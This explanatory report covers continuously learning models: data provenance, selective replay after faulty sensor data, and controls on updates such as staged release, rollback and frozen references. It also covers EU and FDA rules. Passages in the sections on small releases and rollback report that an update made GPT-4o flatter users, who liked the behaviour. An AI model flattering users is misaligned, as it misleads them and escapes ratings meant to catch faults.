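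By default, Apache Flink drops late records from calculations such as an hourly average. Developers can instead have it update the average with late records that arrive within a set period, or collect late records in a separate stream. Waiting longer before calculating the average makes it more complete but delays the result. According to Flink's documentation, some records can be delayed indefinitely, so no cut-off can include every record.

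If the model has already learned from an incomplete average, a correction should carry its own arrival time. A replay uses the event time to place the reading in the right hour and the arrival time to determine which nightly update could have used it. Comparing the two times also helps to find faulty clocks. A sensor whose clock is an hour fast can move the watermark forward and make correct records from other sensors count as late, but its records will show readings arriving before they were taken, which is impossible.

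### Provenance and dataset documentation

Provenance is the recorded history of a piece of data. It covers the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, according to Open Provenance's *The PROV-JSONLD Serialization* (2020). The main standard for describing provenance is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) released in 2013.

In the sensor network, the estimate of 31 ppb is an entity. The nine o'clock calibration, an activity, produced it from two other entities, the sensor's record and the model of 2 March. Another activity, that night's training run, had produced the model from 30 days of records. An engineer can follow these links back from a strange estimate to the data behind it, or forward from a bad record to every model and estimate that depends on it. W3C's copy of *The PROV-JSONLD Serialization* lists the Global Change Information System and Britain's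 *Gazette* among the users of PROV.

Other standards describe whole datasets. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer standard questions, such as why and how they collected the data and what uses are suitable. People can read a datasheet, but software cannot easily act on it. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a machine-readable format for describing machine-learning datasets.

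The current version of the Croissant format, 1.1, dates from 29 January 2026. MLCommons (2026), which develops the format, says this version adds machine-readable provenance and conditions of use. The provenance follows PROV and can apply to a dataset, a file, a column or a single value (MLCommons, *Croissant Format Specification*, 2026).

Croissant also covers "live" datasets that keep growing. If the city saves one file per day, each finished file should have a checksum, a code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. Today's file should not have one yet because it is still growing. Adding new days does not change the dataset's version number, but correcting an old day does, because a model trained on the earlier version learned from different data.

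According to the Open Data Institute, more than 800,000 datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face have Croissant metadata. This figure measures how widely the format is available but not the quality of the descriptions. Sites can generate these descriptions from existing documentation, so any gaps in that documentation may remain.

### Removing a bad source and replaying the training

Suppose the faulty version 3.2 goes live on 3 March, two of the ten sensors beside reference stations receive it, and the operators discover the fault on 17 March. In those two weeks, the model has retrained every night on labelled records, a fifth of which came from sensors reading 5 ppb too high. If the model cannot tell which version produced each record, it learns to subtract about 1 ppb from every reading. The corrected readings are then about 1 ppb too low for the 800 unaffected sensors and still about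 4 ppb too high for the 200 faulty ones.

With the metadata in the table, the operators can repair the model by selective replay:

1. Find every labelled record from a sensor with version 3.2.
2. Load the last model saved before the first of these records entered training.
3. Repeat the 14 nightly updates in their original order without the bad records.
4. Compare the repaired model with the current one on sound reference data.

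Restoring the earlier model without replaying the updates would also lose two weeks of correct records. Excluding the bad records from now on may not be enough, because an old error fades from a running average only gradually. If a model is retrained from scratch on the last 30 days of data, the fault disappears without intervention, but only after a month.

If the operators know exactly what the fault did, they can correct the affected records and keep them. For example, Argo could exactly correct about half of the profiles with wrong pressures, using additional information the floats had sent.

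Replay requires the city to store the raw data, earlier models, settings and code. In *StreamMLOps*, Barry, Montiel and colleagues (2023) built a system that learns continuously to detect malicious web addresses, keeps versions of its model and makes its predictions reproducible. Their experiments compare its speed and memory use with those of batch learning, but do not measure how much the stored versions help after a fault.

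### Records that the model has affected

Researchers simulated hospital models that learn from the effects of their own warnings, then urged hospitals to start tracking the patients affected by predictions. They also called for government guidelines, Mount Sinai reports.

A yes-or-no field for whether the model's score influenced treatment is hard to fill in correctly, because a doctor who sees a high score might have treated the patient anyway. Hospitals can more easily record which score the model produced, whether and when the doctor opened it, and which treatment followed. Analysts can then compare patients whose doctors saw the score with similar patients whose doctors did not.

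For a recommender, the most useful metadata field may be each item's probability of being shown. The correction that removed most of the bias from adaptively collected averages requires these probabilities, which are hard to recover once the model has changed.

### What people have measured

The correction to ocean heat is the best measured benefit in these examples. Removing one group of floats cut the apparent cooling by almost half. The evidence from salinity is weaker. Starting in 2015, an unusual number of Argo's sensors began to read too salty. Argo (2021) reports that the fault was linked to production batches, and that in some batches more than half of the sensors had drifted within two years of deployment.

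Wong and colleagues cite a comparison of five data products based partly on Argo. Four showed a false rise in the ocean's average salinity after 2015, while the fifth, which had stricter quality control, did not. The researchers inferred that the stricter checks made the difference, but the products may differ in other ways too. The disagreement among salinity products tripled between 2015 and 2019, according to Eos' *Are Rogue Argo Floats Skewing Ocean Salinity Data Products?*

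Argo asks users to update their copies of the data often, because the flags and adjusted values change. A model trained on an old copy can keep an error that Argo has since corrected, so the model's provenance should include the download date.

These cases concern averages that scientists calculated, not models that learn continuously. For continuously learning models, the argument for metadata rests mostly on logic and engineering experience. Operators cannot repeat an update without knowing which data and code it used, but this requirement does not show how often they need to repeat one. The QARTOD temperature manual likewise bases its recommended limits on what operators have found workable, not on measured rates of detection and false alarms. A direct test would insert known faults into a stream and compare how quickly teams with and without the metadata find and repair them.

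### When metadata are wrong, missing or harmful

Metadata can contain errors too. If 50 of the 200 updated sensors still reported version 3.1, the apparent rise among sensors reporting that version would be about 0.3 ppb instead of zero. The fault would still be noticeable, but removing every record labelled 3.2 would leave a quarter of the bad sensors in the data. Some archives therefore check the metadata. For example, the Argo profiles that Ireland's Marine Institute publishes include separate quality flags for time and position.

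Someone who fakes a reading can just as easily fake the serial number sent with it. Fields that the receiving system fills in, such as the arrival time, are harder to fake. A digital signature can show that a message came from a device holding a certain secret key, but it doesn't rule out someone manipulating what the sensor measures, for example by holding it over an exhaust pipe.

Storage is cheap for the city, whose 1,000 hourly sensors produce around 5 gigabytes a year at about 600 bytes per record. A service that logs 10 billion clicks a day at the same record size needs 6 terabytes daily. The service can save space by storing facts about each device once and linking each record to them. But if an operator overwrites the calibration date in that shared entry, older records will appear to come from a newly calibrated device.

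Detailed metadata can also identify people. One example in the Croissant specification stores the identity number, gender and age of the person who labelled each image. In a small team, age and gender alone may reveal who labelled an image. A random code for each person is enough to find all the labels from one careless labeller, so a system that needs metadata only for that purpose can leave out the personal details. Stored records are also a target for theft, as Cursor's security incident showed.

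Strict documentation rules can make the data less representative. Suppose 200 of a network's 1,000 sensors are older models that cannot report their software version. They stand in busy streets where pollution averages 40 ppb, while the other 800 average 30 ppb. The average for all 1,000 is 32 ppb, but discarding the undocumented records lowers it to 30 and removes the busiest streets from the data. Operators can instead mark the version as unknown, treat these sensors as a separate group, and check some of them against a calibrated instrument before deciding whether to use their records.

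## Controls on each update: tests, rollback and legal requirements

Clean, well-documented data make a bad update less likely but do not rule it out, so operators also need controls between a newly trained version and its users. Take a hypothetical online assistant that handles a million requests a day and succeeds at half of them. It retrains every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, and learns within an hour whether each request succeeded. Its updates could meet six controls:

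| Control | Failure it catches best | Failure that can pass | Delay before full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on how far the model may move | Sudden, large damage | Slow decline | Seconds to minutes |
| Tests on fixed data | Loss of a known skill | Anything the tests leave out | Minutes to hours |
| Running unseen beside the old version | Crashes, slow answers, unexpected live inputs | Users' reactions | A day or more |
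| Release to 1% of users | Answers that users reject | Rare harms, and bad answers that users like | About two days |
| Automatic rollback | A sharp fall in success after release | Slow decline | None |
| Human approval | Odd behaviour that nobody has measured | Faults too rare or slight to notice | Hours to days |

### Before any user sees the new version

The clipped average and Hu and Duan's penalty limit how far a model's parameters can move in one update. But a small change in parameters can alter many decisions if those decisions depend on a fixed cut-off, such as a risk score above which patients receive extra care. An operator can instead run the old and new versions on the same recent records and hold back the new one if more than, say, 0.5% of its decisions differ. This would also hold back an update that correctly reflects a sudden real change, so someone must be able to lift the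 limit. And 100 updates that each change 0.5% of decisions could together change half of them, unless a second limit applies to how far the model can move in total from a frozen reference version.

Next, the new version answers a fixed set of test cases. These tests protect users only if a bad result can stop the release. At the time of the GPT-4o failure, the tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track progress. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

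In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of live requests, and the system records its answers without showing them to anyone. A run of one full day covers the daily cycle of requests, and a run of a week also covers weekends. A shadow run cannot test a whole conversation, because the user's second message responds to the old version's first answer. Mashar, Chawla and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Health Care*, propose a similar trial period for medical models, in which the model observes, works alongside clinicians and adjusts to local practice.

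### What a small release can detect

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first, and the share grows if the results hold up. The length of each stage depends on the smallest loss the operator wants to detect. To detect a fall of $\Delta$ in a success rate $p$, each version needs about this many cases:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss (80% power). With success near 50%, detecting a one-point loss takes about 40,000 cases per version. Detecting a 0.1-point loss takes 100 times as many, about 4 million. Success rates near 0% or 100% vary less by chance, so detecting a one-point loss from 95% takes about 7,400 cases per version.

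In a 1% release, the old version still serves nearly everyone, so its success rate has almost no sampling error. Detecting a one-point drop in success rate then takes about 20,000 requests to the new version, which the assistant receives in two days. In the five hours between updates, the new version receives about 2,100 requests, enough to detect a drop of about three points. Detecting a drop of a tenth of a point would take eight days even if each version served half of all users. These figures assume that requests are independent, but several requests from the same user provide less information than the same number from different users.

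Rare harms take longer to appear. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 requests, the operator needs about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it, which takes a month at 1% of traffic. Some harms never show up in users' ratings because users like the behavior that causes them, as with GPT-4o. If both versions learn from shared data, the comparison may be biased, as in the A/B tests described earlier.

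Testing both versions on the same fixed data takes fewer cases than testing each on different data, because only the cases that exactly one version gets right affect the comparison. If these make up 5% of the total, about 3,900 test cases are enough to detect a one-percentage-point loss in accuracy, and about 390,000 are enough to detect a loss of a tenth of a point.

### Small losses that accumulate

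Suppose every update makes the assistant worse by a tenth of a point, and the operator compares each version with its predecessor on 40,000 cases per version. The test flags a loss this small only about 5% of the time, barely more often than it flags harmless updates by chance (2.5%). At one update every five hours, a hundred undetected losses of this size add up to ten points in about three weeks. By then the assistant fails at 100,000 more requests a day.

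Comparing each update with a frozen reference makes the decline visible. After ten updates, or about two days, the assistant is one point worse than the reference, and a test on the same 40,000 cases has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After 20 updates the gap is two points, and 10,000 cases give the same chance. Jackson and colleagues mention comparing each new Composer with the previous version, but they don't mention comparing it with an older frozen one.

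The comparison with the previous version is still necessary, because a comparison with the reference alone can miss a drop in score. If the assistant has gained five points since the reference, a fault that lowers its score by two points still leaves it three points above the reference.

The operator can also keep the frozen version in use for a small group of users. But that version becomes outdated, so a growing lead over it may mean only that it is getting worse. If changing requests cut the frozen version's success rate by ten points and the current version's by five, the current version's lead grows even though it serves its users less well than before. The operator therefore needs to track the current version's success rate as well as its lead.

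### Automatic rollback

After release, a drift detector such as CUSUM can monitor the success rate and trigger a return to an older version when it raises an alarm. Suppose the operator accepts at most one false alarm per million requests on average. By the formula for CUSUM's delay, a fall in success from 50% to 40% triggers a rollback after about 690 requests, which takes less than two hours if the new version receives 1% of traffic. A fall to 49% takes about 69,000 requests to detect, or a week at the same share of traffic. Repeating an ordinary significance test at the 5% level as data arrive is a poor substitute, because ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%.

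After a rollback, the records that the faulty version produced are still in the training data, so the next update may reintroduce the fault. The operator should pause learning and remove those records before replaying the updates. The version that OpenAI restored after the GPT-4o failure had some of the same flattery, so the best version to restore is one that has also passed a comparison with an older frozen reference.

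### Human approval and the cost of waiting

People can notice problems that no test measures, as OpenAI's expert testers did with the GPT-4o update. The company now says it will block a launch because of such concerns, even if A/B test results look good, and it plans to let volunteers try some models before release.

The assistant, however, produces about 34 versions a week. At two hours each, reviewing them would take about 67 hours, and most of the updates would be harmless. Reviewers would probably start to approve them by habit, like the engineers who ignore most alerts. Human approval is easier to sustain if it covers only unusual changes, such as a new reward signal, a new data source or an update that exceeds the limit on movement.

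Run one after another, the six controls take at least three days, during which the assistant trains at least 14 newer versions. Waiting can also make training harder because, according to Jackson and colleagues, training on data from older versions is more likely to push a behaviour too far. Composer now receives user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user responds, which would lengthen every live test.

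An operator can run all the controls on one version a week and release only that version, or release every update after the quick controls and run the rest on one version a week. Releasing every update keeps the model more up to date, but a fault that the quick controls miss can affect all users for days.

### How a test set wears out

A test set becomes less reliable each time a team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 100 versions are equally good, and their scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as expected with 10,000 cases and a 50% success rate. The best of the 100 scores will be about 1.25 points too high, so a team that releases that version will report an improvement that is due only to chance.

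Hoeffding's inequality, which also underlies ADWIN, limits this error if the team chose every version before seeing any scores. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, a single score then lies within 1.4 percentage points of the true success rate, and 100 scores all lie within 2.0 points. In continuous learning, each version builds on those that passed earlier tests, so the guarantee no longer holds and the model can gradually adapt to peculiarities of the test set.

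The team can detect this with a second, sealed test set from the same source, which it uses only every few months. If the model gains three points on the routine test but only one on the sealed test, about two points of the gain probably reflect peculiarities of the routine test.

Even a test set that nobody has overused becomes outdated. Mashar and colleagues give the example of a model that was trained in 2018 to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays and cannot tell pneumonia from COVID-19. In 2020, that model would still have scored as well as before on a test set from 2018. An old test can also block a useful update, because if the right answer to some cases has changed, a model that has learned the new answer loses points.

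Replacing the test set breaks the series of scores unless the team runs the same versions on both sets:

| Version | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | 60% | 52% |
| Current version | 66% | 59% |

The reference scores eight points lower on the new test than on the old one, so the new cases are harder. The current version scores seven points lower, which would look like a decline without the reference, but it leads the reference by six points on the old test and seven on the new one. The team can measure later versions by their lead over the reference on the new test, as long as it keeps the reference and its software in working order.

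Mashar and colleagues propose a national "golden" test set for each medical use, which an expert panel would renew after large changes in clinical practice. Hospitals would add their own test sets to reflect local patients and equipment. The national set would check minimum competence, and the local ones would show when a model needs retraining for a particular hospital.

### The European Union's AI Act

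The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for purposes such as hiring, education and credit assessment (Annex III) and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. Article 15 also requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning. It sets no numerical limit and prescribes no method, so a hospital could consider hold-out patients, for example, but does not have to use them.

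These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release under a written plan. The European Commission's *Recital 155* cites the risks of systems that continue to learn as one reason for this duty. According to the law firm CMS, providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The 2026 regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the monitoring duty probably has no practical effect before December 2027, although the regulation did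 not expressly postpone it. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation does not specify whether weight changes from learning count as design changes.

Once the rules apply, a substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 128* exempts changes through continued learning if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, notes that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among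 the companies that gave support or input to the series.)

CERRE finds the line between routine retraining and substantial modification unclear. One unclear case is a company retraining a hiring model on the latest 12 months of applications, which slightly changes its accuracy for different demographic groups. The Commission's guidelines on this question were still pending in June 2026. According to the law firm article *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, it is also unclear how the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules apply together.

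An approved update to one system can also harm another. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses one model to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise alarms on the ward. The ward model uses looser alarm thresholds for patients with a low risk rating. Suppose an update makes the risk model more accurate overall but moves 50 of 1,000 patients from high to low risk. The ward model then applies the looser thresholds to those 50, although nobody has changed or retested it. Tests of the risk model alone would show only its improved accuracy.

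### Change control plans for medical devices in the United States

American manufacturers normally need a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law of 29 December 2022 allows the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no further submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers models that people update and models that update automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning". A plan has three parts:

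- The description of modifications specifies the planned changes and how the device should perform afterwards.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The current edition of the FDA's guidance, from August 2025, keeps this structure. The guidance is not binding. It recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from other sites. By law, the FDA can also require manufacturers to give notice if a device does not work as intended under its plan.

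Many medical devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a change control plan, the law requires the comparison to use the version from before any changes under the plan. For example, if updates under the plan lowered the share of tumours a detector finds from 90% to 87%, a competitor whose product finds 87% could not use the updated version as its standard. The rule does not make manufacturers compare their own updates with the original version. A plan's acceptance criteria would have to require that.

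### Too loose or too slow?

There is little public evidence of how these plans work in practice. Mashar and colleagues found only one manufacturer that had used such a plan, for heart ultrasound software, but their literature search ended in June 2022, before the law existed. The FDA reports that most of the submissions with plans it had reviewed by December 2024 were for machine-learning devices, but its guidance gives no total. Neither the agency nor Mashar and colleagues report how often manufacturers update devices under a plan, or whether those devices fail less often than others.

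Mashar and colleagues object that the plans leave too much to manufacturers, who monitor their own products, and too little to the clinicians who use those products. They would have a national body do the monitoring. They also consider the system too rigid, because approved models are locked in practice and a plan allows only the changes it lists.

Others also find the rules too narrow. The FDA has proposed separate guidance on change plans for all medical devices. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* (2024) criticises that draft for excluding a change to a device with heart-rhythm alarms, even though the change seems unlikely to create a new risk. The draft also recommends including "only a limited number" of changes in each plan. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the final guidance for AI devices considers nearly the same kinds of change suitable as its draft did.

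Delaying updates can make a model less accurate, as at Perth Children's Hospital, where bed errors were larger with quarterly retraining. If a regulator took three months to review each new version, patients would get the older, less accurate model in the meantime. Approving a plan for updates in advance avoids that wait, but safety then depends on the tests in the plan. If those tests compare each version only with its predecessor, the model could lose ten points over 100 updates even if the manufacturer followed the plan exactly.
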